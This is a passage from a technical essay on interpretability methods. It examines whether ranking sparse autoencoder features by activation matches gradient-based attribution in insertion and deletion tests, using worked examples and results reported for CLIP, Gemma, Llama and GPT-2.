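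With activations of 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1, the squares are 100, 25, 16, 4 and 1, and the weighted-sum formula gives an insertion AUC of 0.800. A perfect attribution method and the activation order both score 0.800, while a random order averages 0.5. If the method were compared only with the random order, the large gap could seem impressive, even though ranking by activation produces the same gap.

Squared reconstruction error, the squared distance between the edited state and the original, behaves the same way. With orthogonal directions, this error is the sum of f_i² over the removed features, since the bias is in both states and cancels. Removing feature i therefore adds f_i² to the error, regardless of which other features are already missing. For any k, removing the k most active features gives the largest error, and keeping only the k most active gives the smallest. No attribution method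 can therefore do better than ranking by activation at any step of either test.

Gradient times activation fails on this output because the error is at its minimum on the intact state, so the gradient there is zero and every feature scores zero. Single-feature removal and integrated gradients both recover f_i², up to sign, so they give the same order as activation but require more computation.

The cosine similarity between the edited and original states is another such output. If the feature directions are orthogonal, it equals the square root of the kept features' share of Σ f_i², so the same order is best.

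Squared activations are a sensible measure of what the state consists of. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), for example, calls a feature dominant if it carries a large share of the squared activations, and compares the dominant features with the leading principal components, the directions in which the data vary most.

But a model's prediction can depend on a small part of the state. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed sets of SAE features from a language model and counted how often its behavior on a set of statements changed. Removing the 16 features whose directions lined up best with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the state, took away 13.9% of the state's length and changed the behavior on 6.1% of statements. Removing another set took away only 5.7% of the length but changed the behavior on 12.1%.

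In the same experiment, a third set chosen by combining alignment with activation changed the behavior on 17.6% of statements, which also shows why ignoring activation would be a mistake.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates size from effect within each feature by splitting the feature's contribution to the state into a part along the first principal component, the direction in which the state varies most, and a part orthogonal to it. For the 50 most important features in GPT-2, removing whole contributions one feature at a time raised the model's prediction loss by a total of 4.834 nats (a unit of log-probability). Removing just the orthogonal parts raised it by 4.713, while removing just the parts along the principal component raised it by only 0.055.

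The principal component still mattered when it was removed from many features' contributions at once. Removing the parts along it raised the loss by 4.433 nats, compared with 1.982 for the orthogonal parts and 5.652 for the whole contributions. When features share a direction, the remaining ones can compensate for the removal of one, so a ranking built from single removals may understate their combined effect.

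### How much overlap the argument tolerates

Real feature directions overlap a little, so the sensitivity in the squared-length case is f_i plus interference. Setting the bias and reconstruction error aside, suppose no two active features have directions with a cosine larger than c in size, and let R be the sum of all activations except f_i and f_j. The difference between the two sensitivities is

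d_i · h − d_j · h = (f_i − f_j)(1 − cos_ij) + Σ f_k (cos_ik − cos_jk), summed over the other features k

If f_i is the larger activation, the first term is at least (f_i − f_j)(1 − c). Each cosine in the second term can be as low as −c or as high as c, so this term is never below −2cR. The more active feature therefore keeps the higher sensitivity if

(f_i − f_j)(1 − c) > 2cR

The same inequality implies that d_i · h is positive, so f_i (d_i · h) and f_j (d_j · h) also keep their order.

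This worst case is very pessimistic. Suppose 100 features are active at around strength 1 in a state with 2,304 dimensions, the width of Gemma-2-2B. If their directions are random, a typical cosine between two of them is 1/√2,304, or 0.021, and the largest among the 4,950 pairs is about 0.08. The bound then guarantees the order of two activations only if they differ by about 17, although all of them are near 1.

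The bound assumes that every overlap works against the more active feature. Overlaps with random signs mostly cancel, and the typical interference on one feature is √100 × 0.021, or about 0.21. The interference on two features differs by about 0.29, so if their activations differ by 0.6, their sensitivities have the same order as their activations about 98% of the time. Most errors occur between features with similar activations.

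A better arrangement of the directions would reduce interference only slightly. Shi and colleagues review a bound on total squared overlap, which implies that even the best possible arrangement of 16,384 directions in this space has a root-mean-square cosine of 0.019. If the 100 active features were chosen at random from that arrangement, the typical interference would fall from 0.21 to 0.19.

*Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) proves a related guarantee that has the same weakness as the worst-case bound. The squared length of h differs from the sum of squared activations by at most a fraction c(n − 1) of that sum, where n is the number of features in the dictionary. When a dictionary has more directions than dimensions, some combination of the directions adds up to zero, so h can be zero while the activations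 are not. The fraction is therefore at least 1. Counting only the active features replaces n with 100, but with c = 0.08 the fraction is still about 8.

#### Directions in trained dictionaries

The feature directions in trained SAEs overlap more than these calculations assume. Lee and colleagues use a standard result on random projections to derive that a dictionary of n directions in m dimensions should be able to keep overlap below √(20 ln n / m). For a GPT-2 dictionary with 16 times as many features as the model's 768 dimensions, this limit is about 0.5, which is generous, but they report that pretrained SAEs often exceed it.

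One badly overlapping pair is enough to exceed a limit on the largest cosine, so exceeding it doesn't mean that most pairs overlap. Two near-duplicate features raise each other's sensitivity, so both gain attribution relative to features with no duplicate. Suppose features with activations 3 and 2 have a cosine of 0.9, and a third feature with activation 3.5 is orthogonal to both. In the squared-length case, the attributions are 3 × 4.8 = 14.4, 2 × 4.7 = 9.4 and 3.5² = 12.25. The feature with activation 3 overtakes the one with 3.5, but the two near-duplicates keep their order.

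The typical error depends more on the average squared cosine than on the largest cosine. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, use this average to bound how much changing one feature alters the effects of others. They also fine-tuned a 65,536-feature SAE for Gemma-2-2B while penalising squared overlaps between directions. Overlap fell steadily as they increased the penalty from zero, so ordinary training had left much avoidable overlap. After they adapted the language model to each SAE, its accuracy on school mathematics problems was about the same with and without the penalty. For image models, *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) similarly reports high but imperfect orthogonality for every type of SAE it tested.

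The bias and the reconstruction error can move a feature's sensitivity further from its activation than the other features do. Each adds its dot product with d_i to the sensitivity. If the bias has length 50 and a cosine of −0.1 with a feature's direction, it contributes −5. A feature with activation 3 then has a sensitivity of about −2, and removing it makes the state longer.

### When activations vary much more than sensitivities

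Activation can also stand in for attribution when F has nothing to do with the length of h. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log |a_i| = log f_i + log |s_i|

The term that varies more across features has more influence on the order. If the two terms are independent, with standard deviations σ_f and σ_s, the correlation between log activation and log absolute attribution is

σ_f / √(σ_f² + σ_s²)

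The correlation is 0.95 when the standard deviations are 1.5 and 0.5, and it drops to 0.71 when they are equal. In natural logarithms, a standard deviation of 1.5 means that a feature one standard deviation above the average is about 4.5 times as active as the average one, and 0.5 corresponds to a factor of about 1.6.

The effect on the AUC follows if we also assume that the logs are normally distributed, all sensitivities are positive, and F is additive over a large number of active features. The weighted-sum formula weights each feature's effect by the share of features ranked below it. Averaging over the distribution gives an expected insertion AUC of Φ(√(σ_f² + σ_s²)/√2) for the attribution order and Φ(σ_f/√2) for the activation order, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table keeps the total spread fixed, so the expected AUC for the attribution order is always 0.868.

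| Spread of log activation | Spread of log sensitivity | Correlation | Pairs in the same order | AUC of activation order | Shortfall from attribution order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.856 | 0.013 |
| 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.71 | 75% | 0.785 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.32 | 60% | 0.638 | 0.230 |

In the top row, the activation order misorders one pair in ten but lowers the AUC by only 0.013, because the misordered pairs tend to have similar attributions and swapping them has little effect on the curve. Even in the middle row, where sensitivities vary as much as activations, the activation order scores far above the 0.5 of a random order. An activation order can therefore score well without closely matching the attribution order.

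Sorting by sensitivity alone reverses the pattern, giving 0.638 in the top row and 0.856 in the bottom row. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) gives a real example of high activation making up for low sensitivity. It ranks SAE features of image patches by their influence on a feature of the vector that summarises the whole image. The feature with the second-highest attribution ranked only 146th by sensitivity. Its average sensitivity was a quarter of the top feature's, but its average activation, 239, was large enough to keep its attribution high.

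The formula assumes that a feature's activation is independent of the output's sensitivity to it. The two orders agree better than the formula predicts if the output is more sensitive to the more active features, and usually worse if it is less sensitive to them. When the spreads are equal and the relation is perfectly inverse, every feature has the same attribution, so activation gives no information about it.

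Averaging over a task adds another complication. When one ranking covers many inputs, a feature's average attribution is

mean of f_i s_i = (mean f_i)(mean s_i) + covariance of f_i and s_i

Suppose a feature has activation 4 and sensitivity 1 on one input, and activation 0 and sensitivity −1 on another. Its average attribution is 2, all of it from the covariance between activation and sensitivity. Its average sensitivity is zero, so the feature would seem not to matter if we multiplied the averages instead. Two features with the same average activation and average sensitivity can therefore have different average attributions.

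### Why near-orthogonal directions are not enough

Near-orthogonality is a relation between feature directions. Sensitivity is a relation between a feature direction and the gradient of F, and the first places almost no restriction on the second. If the active features have orthogonal directions, then for any list of sensitivities s_1, s_2 and so on, the gradient

∇F = s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + …

produces exactly that list. A state with 2,304 dimensions and 100 active features has plenty of room for any combination.

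Suppose the activations are again 10, 5, 4, 2 and 1 and the directions are still exactly orthogonal, but F is a weighted sum that gives the features sensitivities of 0, 0.6, 0.5, 2 and 1.

| Activation f_i | Sensitivity s_i | Attribution a_i | Activation rank | Attribution rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

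The attribution order has an insertion AUC of 0.70. The activation order scores 0.44, below the 0.5 of a random order, because it inserts a feature with no effect first and the most important feature fourth. Only the output differs from the earlier example, where it was the squared length of the same state and no order could beat the activation order.

A random gradient can also cause this. If ∇F points in a random direction unrelated to the features, each sensitivity is approximately a draw from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half are negative. The logarithm of a sensitivity's absolute value has a standard deviation of π/√8, or about 1.11.

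If log activation has a standard deviation of 1.5, its correlation with log absolute attribution is 0.80, so activation gives a fair idea of which features have large effects, but not of whether they raise or lower F. Averaged over random gradients, restoring the most active features first raises F no faster than restoring features in random order, since each feature is as likely to lower F as to raise it. Ranking by signed attribution raises F faster because it first restores the features that raise F.

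#### How far the gradient must line up with the state

Trained networks probably lie between these extremes, with a gradient that points neither along h nor in a random direction. Such a gradient is the sum of a part along h and a part at right angles to it. With near-orthogonal features, the part along h adds something proportional to f_i to each sensitivity, as in the squared-length case. The part at right angles adds noise if we assume it is random.

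For 100 features with activations around 1, the state has a length of about 10. For a typical feature, the two contributions are then the same size when the cosine between ∇F and h is about 0.2. At that cosine, about 84% of the sensitivities are positive, compared with half for a random gradient. A fairly modest alignment would therefore give most active features sensitivities of the same sign, which helps activation predict attribution, but the sizes of the sensitivities would still vary a lot.

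At one common place in a language model, this alignment is exactly zero. After the last layer, the model normalises h before multiplying it by the output matrix. Doubling h changes nothing after normalisation, so F doesn't change when h moves along its own direction, and the gradient is at right angles to h (apart from a tiny constant that many models add for numerical stability). It follows that

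Σ f_i s_i + b · ∇F + e · ∇F = 0

The features' attributions must cancel against each other, the bias or the reconstruction error. The squared-length argument cannot apply, even if the directions are orthogonal. Methods such as RelP avoid this constraint by treating the normalisation as a constant, which modifies the gradient. Two attribution methods can therefore differ in how closely their attributions follow activation, even on the same features and the same output.

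### Headroom

In the original five-feature example, the attributions were 5, 3, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose the activations are 10, 6, 2, 1 and 1.6, and the sensitivities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.25. Ranking by activation then swaps the last two features but leaves the first three in the correct order. The insertion AUC is 0.728, compared with 0.732 when ranking by attribution.

We define *headroom* as the best AUC that any known ordering reaches minus the AUC of the activation order. It is the most that an attribution method could improve on the activation order's score by using information beyond the activations.

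| Output | Best AUC | Activation order | Random order | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the state | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Original five features | 0.732 | 0.728 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| Sensitivities of 0, 0.6, 0.5, 2 and 1 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.5 | 0.26 |

A method that scores 0.732 on the original five features beats the random order by 0.232, but ranking by activation alone already beats it by 0.228. On real data, variation between inputs could easily hide a difference of 0.004.

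Calculating headroom requires an estimate of the best AUC, which is easy to get only when F is additive. When features can replace one another, ranking them by the measured effect of zeroing each one can fall short of the best AUC, although *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information (2026)* suggests that this ranking should be the theoretical upper bound for insertion and deletion tests that track probability. In the earlier example with two interchangeable features, F = 0.7 × max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3 × x_3, this ranking had the worst insertion AUC of all.

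With few features, a tester can find the best order exactly. Every order is a path that adds one feature at a time, so the tester can run the model once on each subset and search for the path with the largest area under its curve. Fifteen features have 32,768 subsets, which is feasible for a small model, but 100 features have far too many. A greedy search, which always adds the feature that raises F most, needs 5,050 runs for 100 features. It can miss features that raise F only in combination, as in the product of two features. For larger problems, the tester can optimise the ranking directly, as Møller and colleagues do for pixels.

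Unless F is additive or the tester has run every subset, the result is only a lower limit on the true headroom, because the search may have missed a better order. A small estimate could mean that the activations are sufficient or that the search was poor. A large estimate from an unconstrained optimiser may be too high, because some of the extra area could come from pathway rerouting, which a faithful attribution method shouldn't reproduce.

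A few studies have compared ranking by activation with other rankings. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) compared it with gradient-based and random rankings for the filters of image models. *From What to How* (2025) tested it on SAE features in the image model CLIP, where ranking by activation did worse than ranking by gradient times activation.

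When the two curves coincide, they give no reason to prefer the attribution method, because a method that simply returned the activations would have produced nearly the same curve. The attribution scores may still be exactly right, as they are in the original five-feature example, where they match the true effects yet gain only 0.004. They may also contain correct information that the AUC doesn't measure, such as how much larger one effect is than another.

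The same problem arises in comparisons between two attribution methods. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tested SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, on the SAE features of one model. Scores computed separately for each input identified important features better than scores averaged over the dataset, but this advantage disappeared once the comparison controlled for which features were active. The per-input scores were still better at predicting the direction of a feature's effect, which can't be determined from activation alone.

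When both rankings give the same curve, evidence for the attribution method has to come from another source. OpenAI, for instance, uses attribution to select SAE features that are likely to cause a given behavior, then checks them separately by steering the model with those features and grading the new completions.

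## How closely activation tracks attribution in trained models

In experiments on trained models, activation only partly tracks attribution. In the image model CLIP, removing the most active features first gives a much better deletion curve than removing features in random order, but a worse one than ranking them by gradient times activation. In language models that answer questions about a passage, activation does far worse than attribution. When an attribution method seems to rank features well, part of its success can come from separating active features from inactive ones.

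### Deletion curves in CLIP

CLIP has an image network and a text network, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. The output F is the cosine similarity between an image vector and a text vector. *From What to How* runs both tests on SAE features from the last block of the image network. The SAE has 30,000 features, at most 64 of which are active on any image. The main experiment uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs from 100 classes, with the class name as the text. The replacement value is zero, and the deletion test stops after ten features.

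The Energy ranking multiplies each feature's activation by the length of its direction. All directions in this SAE have length one, so Energy gives the same order as activation. The Logit Lens ranking ignores activation. It passes each feature's direction through CLIP's final processing steps, then uses the cosine between the result and the text vector. The random order shuffles only the active features, because inserting or deleting an inactive one has no effect.

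The table gives the deletion areas in percent similarity, where lower is better. The ranges cover two versions of the test, one that ranks features separately for each image and one that uses a single ranking per class.

| Ranking | Deletion area |
|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | about 17 |
| Integrated gradients | 16.9–17.7 |
| Activation times Logit Lens | 16.6–17.5 |
| Logit Lens alone | 20.0 |
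| Activation alone | 19.2–21.5 |
| Random order of active features | 25.3–25.7 |

Gradient times activation beats the activation order by roughly 2.4 to 4.7 points, and the activation order beats the random order by 3.9 to 6.5. Activation alone therefore achieves between 45% and 73% of gradient times activation's improvement over random. Logit Lens alone does about as well as activation. The product of the two does about as well as the gradient methods, so most of the remaining improvement comes from combining how strongly a feature is present with how well it matches the text.

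The insertion results show the same pattern. The activation order has an area of about 20, compared with 10 for the random order, but gradient times activation restores the similarity faster. The standard errors are about 0.01, so the choice of images is unlikely to explain these gaps, although a different SAE might change them.

The activation order has a specific problem at the first step. In the two largest CLIP models, the most active feature sometimes contributes nothing to the similarity or even lowers it. The formula for the attribution score shows how this can happen. If one small constant in CLIP's normalisation is ignored, gradient times activation is proportional to

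activation × (cosine of feature with text − F × cosine of feature with image)

The subtracted term appears because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the image vector. A feature that makes up much of the image vector but matches the text poorly pulls that vector away from the text.

Suppose the image vector has length one, F is 0.3 and the feature directions are orthogonal, and ignore the processing steps between the SAE and the image vector. One feature has activation 0.5 and a cosine of 0.05 with the text. Its cosine with the image equals its activation, so the bracket is 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.5 = −0.10, and removing the feature raises F to 0.318. Another feature has activation 0.2 and a cosine of 0.4 with the text. Its bracket is 0.34, and removing it lowers F to 0.225. Ordering by activation would remove the wrong feature first, even though the directions are orthogonal.

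When each class gets a single ranking, the images used to compute the averages also matter. With averages from 500 random images instead of images of the class, every ranking that depends on the images did much worse, and Logit Lens did best. Average activation over unrelated images mostly reflects which features are common, and few of those help identify a particular class.

The same paper uses activation as a substitute for attribution in one place. To search for unexpected features, it keeps those whose average activation on their 20 strongest images exceeds 3. At that stage the search does not use a particular text, so there is no F to attribute. Activation is a sensible filter here because a feature that is never strongly active has little chance to affect any output.

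### Masking features during question answering

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, made a similar comparison in a language model, Gemma 2 9B Instruct. Each input was a passage of about 120 words and a question whose answer appears in the passage. They kept only the questions the model answered correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They ranked the features of an SAE at layer 9 in two ways. The baseline ranked features by their average activation over the input tokens. Their own method, GradSAE, ranked them by the average of gradient times activation over the same tokens and kept only features with a positive average.

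They then set the highest-ranked features to zero at every token and counted how often the model still gave exactly the right answer. This amounts to measuring a few points on a deletion curve, with accuracy instead of a raw score.

| Features removed | Accuracy after removing by activation | Accuracy after removing by attribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
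| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| About 51 | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Removing the top ten features ranked by attribution does slightly more damage than removing the top 51 ranked by activation. The size of the edits probably can't explain this, because if the feature directions have similar lengths, removing the features with the largest activations usually moves the state further.

Shu and colleagues don't report results for removing features in random order, so activation's advantage over chance is unknown. They report that removing the lowest-ranked features leaves accuracy above 98% for both methods, but this can't replace a random-order test because those features may be barely active, and removing them would then change very little.

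#### What the two rankings have in common

The two lists of about 51 features share 18% of their members, or about nine. How many they would share by chance depends on the size of the pool they are drawn from. About 103 features are active at a single token, but the pool is probably much larger, because both rankings average over all the tokens and different tokens activate different features. Two random lists of 51 would share about half their members if the pool contained 103 features, but only two or three members if it contained 1,000. The activation list could therefore be much closer to the attribution list than chance would predict and still miss most of it.

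For two different questions about the same passage, the activation lists share 90% of their members, while the attribution lists share 50%. Changing the question can change the answer entirely, but it changes only a few words of the input, so most activations stay the same. We would expect this of a ranking that doesn't depend on F. A tester who used activation to explain the answers to five questions about one passage would give nearly the same explanation for each.

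Activation does even worse at later layers. The table shows accuracy after removing the top half of the features.

| Layer of Gemma 2 9B | Removed by activation | Removed by attribution | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 53.4% | 30.6% | 22.8 points |
| 20 | 73.8% | 9.1% | 64.8 points |
| 31 | 69.5% | 6.5% | 63.0 points |

Some of the wrong answers are nearly right. Removing features by attribution at layer 20 lowers exact accuracy to 9%, but a score that gives credit for overlapping words falls only to 38%. Removing features by activation leaves that score at 83%, so the gap between the two methods is smaller than it is for exact accuracy, but still large. One possible reason for the difference between layers, which Shu and colleagues don't test, is that some late features push directly towards a particular answer, while many of the most active ones still describe the passage.

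The same pattern appears at layer 25 of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Removing ten features leaves 80% accuracy when they are chosen by activation and 58% when they are chosen by attribution. Removing about 26 leaves 66% and 49%, respectively. Most of the Llama scores are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that this experiment used few questions, so the size of the gap is less reliable than its direction.

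In another test, swapping in the top ten features from a different question about the passage made the model answer that question 8.0% of the time when the features were ranked by attribution and 4.6% when they were ranked by activation. Both methods usually failed, so features that are necessary for an answer are often not enough to produce it.

### When the advantage comes from being active

A method can also look better than it is because its scores depend on which features are active. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* tests for this directly on single-sentence film reviews, using GPT-2 Small and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7.

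The attribution scores explain a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the SAE activations to predict whether a review is positive. The paper uses two probes, one linear and one with a hidden layer of 32 units. The tester, however, measures effects on GPT-2 itself, by removing a feature and recording the change in how much more likely the model makes "wonderful" than "awful" as the next word. A score could therefore be perfectly accurate for the probe and still fail to predict the effect on GPT-2.

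For each of 100 sentences, the paper compares SHAP scores computed on that sentence with SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 reviews. The candidates are the top 20 features from each list. The paper uses rank correlations between the sizes of scores and effects ("importance") and between their signed values ("direction").

Features with high average scores are often inactive in a particular sentence, and removing an inactive feature has no effect. Per-sentence scores have a built-in advantage because they depend on the sentence's own activations. To control for this, the paper repeats the comparison using only candidates that are active in the sentence.

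| Probe and candidates | Importance: per sentence | Importance: average | Direction: per sentence | Direction: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear, active only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Hidden layer, all | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Hidden layer, active only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Across all candidate features, the per-sentence scores predict importance better than the average scores in all 100 sentences. This advantage disappears when only active features are compared. The remaining difference could be chance with the linear probe (p = 0.07), and the average scores are clearly better with the hidden layer. Most of the original advantage therefore came from separating active features from inactive ones, which the activations alone would have done.

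The per-sentence scores may still contain a little information about importance beyond activation. When the paper keeps all the candidates and controls for each feature's exact activation, the scores correlate with importance at 0.18 for the linear probe and 0.15 for the other. These correlations are small, but they show that SHAP doesn't just reproduce the activation order. The paper doesn't report how well the activation order itself predicts importance, which would have been the most direct comparison.

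#### The result for direction

Even under the control, the per-sentence scores still predict direction among active features better than the average scores do in 88% of sentences with the linear probe and 92% with the hidden layer. The paper concludes that averaging destroys information about direction.

Much of this gap comes from how poorly the average scores do, since the per-sentence correlations are only 0.14 and 0.09. The average scores have correlations of −0.31 and −0.44, so reversing all their signs would make them better predictors than the per-sentence scores. The way the paper computes the averages may be responsible. For the linear probe, a SHAP score is the probe's weight times the difference between the feature's activation and its average over 100 reference reviews. Averaging over 2,000 other reviews gives

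weight × (average activation in the 2,000 reviews − average activation in the 100 reference reviews)

Both groups are random samples from the same dataset, so the expected difference between their averages is zero. The sign of the average score therefore depends largely on which 100 reviews were used as the reference. All 100 test sentences share that reference, so its chance variation can shift their scores in the same direction, and a small p-value across sentences doesn't rule this out. The size of the average score can still be informative, because a large weight multiplies the noise.

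Another result in the paper fits this explanation. Across 116 features active on at least 5% of reviews, the probe's raw weights correlate at 0.41 with the direction of the effect of increasing a feature, while the average SHAP scores correlate at −0.05. If the replacement value were zero, the average score would be the weight times the average activation, which keeps the weight's sign. The loss of direction may therefore come more from the paper's choice of replacement value than from averaging.

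#### Adding and removing sentiment words

Ordinary reviews make it hard to tell whether a low correlation means the scores are wrong or the test is too noisy. The paper therefore creates pairs of sentences with a known difference. In 100 pairs, it deletes the only sentiment word in a review. In another 100, it adds a clause made of "it was" and a sentiment word to a neutral sentence.

GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" moves in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions and 70% of the additions. The paper then checks whether attribution can pick out the features whose activations changed. It measures the probability that a changed feature scores higher than a randomly chosen one, so 0.5 is chance.

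| Scores | Word added: features identified | Word removed: features identified | Word added: correlation with effects | Word removed: correlation with effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, per sentence | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| SHAP, average | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Probe weights | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.17 | −0.10 |

Both kinds of SHAP score identify the changed features well when a word is added, but perform close to chance when one is removed. The paper suggests that removing a word changes many features, each by too little to detect.

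Differences in activation could also explain the asymmetry. If the scores come from the edited sentence, a feature that responds to a deleted word is inactive and will usually have a small score, while a feature that responds to an added word is active and can have a large one. Ranking features by activation might show the same asymmetry, but the paper doesn't include that ranking. The additions also change more than the deletions do, because they put a whole clause at the end of the sentence, where the paper measures activations.

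### Splitting the average effect of removal

Guo and colleagues also remove features and measure the effect, but they calculate both the attribution scores and the effects for the same output, the log-probability of the correct answer. They test GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with an SAE at one layer of each. The eleven tasks include naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers. They use 7,063 prompts to select features and 1,755 others to evaluate them.

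An example from Gemma-2-9B shows that a larger edit can have a smaller effect. For "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues rank features by a statistical score computed from activations and outputs on ordinary prompts. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changes the probability, while removing the 23rd raises it to 0.403, although that edit is only a quarter as large. The gradient predicts both results closely. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

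To measure how common it is, they split each feature's average attribution into the same two parts as the earlier formula for averaging over a task. The first is the product of average activation and average sensitivity, which they call the *mean-activation term*, and the second is the *covariance term*. For features active at several tokens, they add up the terms over the token positions. They compute the averages within groups of prompts that share a task, an answer and a length, so differences between tasks don't inflate the covariance.

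| Model | Estimates | Covariance term is larger | Covariance reverses the sign | Median share of covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 52% | 26% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 34% | 17% | 38% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 39% | 18% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 17% | 4% | 27% |

Each estimate is for one feature on one task. The last column compares the covariance term with the sum of both terms, ignoring signs. For GPT-2, multiplying the two averages would give the wrong sign for about a quarter of the estimates. Replacing activations with their task averages instead of zero gives similar figures, from 22% to 52% in the third column.

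Despite its name, the mean-activation term also includes the average sensitivity, which can't be determined from the activations. When the covariance term is small, a tester can average activation and sensitivity separately and multiply the results, but still needs to know both. The percentages therefore don't measure how often the activation order is wrong.

They are also uncertain for individual features. Each group has at most eleven prompts, and only 58 of 447 covariance terms in Gemma-2-9B are distinguishable from zero after correcting for the number of tests. In GPT-2, 24 of 46 (52%) are, but that share depends on a few tasks with many features and falls to 32% when every task has equal weight.

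#### Rare features have larger covariance terms

The method of choosing features has a large effect on these results. For a feature at a single position, the size of the covariance term relative to the mean-activation term is

|correlation of activation and sensitivity| × (spread of activation / its mean) × (spread of sensitivity / its mean)

where spread means standard deviation and the ratios ignore signs. A feature that is active at the same strength on half of all prompts has a spread equal to its mean. If it is active on one prompt in ten, the spread is three times the mean. Suppose the correlation is 0.4 and the sensitivity's spread equals its mean. The covariance term is then 0.4 times the mean-activation term for the common feature and 1.2 times for the rare one.

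In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues consider only features active at the final token on at least 10% of prompts. They regress the output on the state's position along each feature's direction and choose the features with the steepest slopes. The covariance term is larger for just 3% to 4% of these features in the two Gemma models and 11% in Llama. A different SAE for Gemma gives a similarly low figure, so the difference seems to come from how the features were selected and not from the particular SAE.

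#### Predicting the effect on one prompt

Guo and colleagues also predict the effect of removing a single feature from a single prompt. One prediction multiplies the feature's activation by the gradient on that prompt. Another multiplies the same activation by the average gradient over other prompts in the group. The errors below are in standard deviations of the answer's log-probability.

| Model | Error with the prompt's own gradient | Error with the average gradient | Correct sign with own gradient |
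|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.026 | 0.054 | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.097 | 0.115 | 91% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.082 | 0.091 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.009 | 0.032 | 97% |

Using the prompt's own gradient halves the error in GPT-2 and cuts it by almost three quarters in Llama, but by only 16% and 10% in the two Gemma models. In Gemma, combining the activation on a new prompt with a sensitivity measured on similar prompts therefore predicts nearly as well as using the prompt's own gradient. This helps when computing a gradient for every input would take too much compute, but it still requires information that activation alone doesn't provide.

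The figures for the sign exclude removals that had no effect. For comparison, predictions from the regression slopes get the sign right only 17% to 35% of the time. They can fall below the 50% expected from guessing because the regression uses activations at the final token only. It predicts no change for features that are inactive there, and Guo and colleagues count each of these predictions as an error.

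These results are much stronger than the correlations of 0.09 to 0.14 for direction in the SHAP experiment. The measures and tasks differ, but a likely reason is that Guo and colleagues differentiate the same output whose change they measure. In the SHAP experiment, the gap between the probe and GPT-2 could make a good attribution method look poor.

Gradients can predict the sign of most single removals correctly and still rank the features wrongly. In the Gemma models, the gradient predictions correlate at only about 0.6 with the measured effects. Sensitivity also becomes a worse guide as the step grows. Guo and colleagues move the state along each candidate feature's direction and find which feature changes the output most per unit of movement. For small steps, this is the feature with the highest sensitivity in all 28 combinations of model and task. The number falls to 16 when the step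 is as long as the feature's maximum activation, and to 5 at five times that length. Choosing a feature at random would be right in about 3.

### Choosing features by differences in activation

Researchers often look for features that are more active when a model shows a certain behavior than when it doesn't. This uses more information than ranking features by activation on a single input, because it takes the model's output into account. To test a version of this method, Guo and colleagues sort prompts by the probability of the correct answer and choose the features whose average activation differs most between the top and bottom thirds. They then remove up to ten features at once on prompts they didn't use for the selection.

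The table compares this with choosing features by attribution or by the correlation between activation and output. The values are average changes in the answer's log-probability, again in standard deviations and ignoring sign.

| Model | Chosen by attribution | Chosen by difference in activation | Chosen by correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
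| Gemma-2-9B | 2.17 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

In three models, the features chosen by attribution have much larger effects than those chosen by difference in activation, but in Gemma-2-2B the difference in activation does just as well. Across the 28 combinations of model and task, attribution does better than difference in activation in 24 and better than correlation in all 28. Its advantage over the statistical score from the Turkey example is smaller. Attribution does better than that score in 23 combinations but worse on average in Gemma-2-2B, and the overall difference could be due to the choice of tasks.

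The comparison favors attribution in one respect. Guo and colleagues choose the attribution set to maximize the predicted combined effect, so its features tend to push the answer in the same direction. The other methods ignore direction, so they may choose features whose effects cancel out. A fairer test would compare sets all chosen to lower the output, or add up the absolute effects of removing each feature separately. The low scores for activation differences could come partly from choosing unimportant features and partly from mixing important ones with opposite effects.

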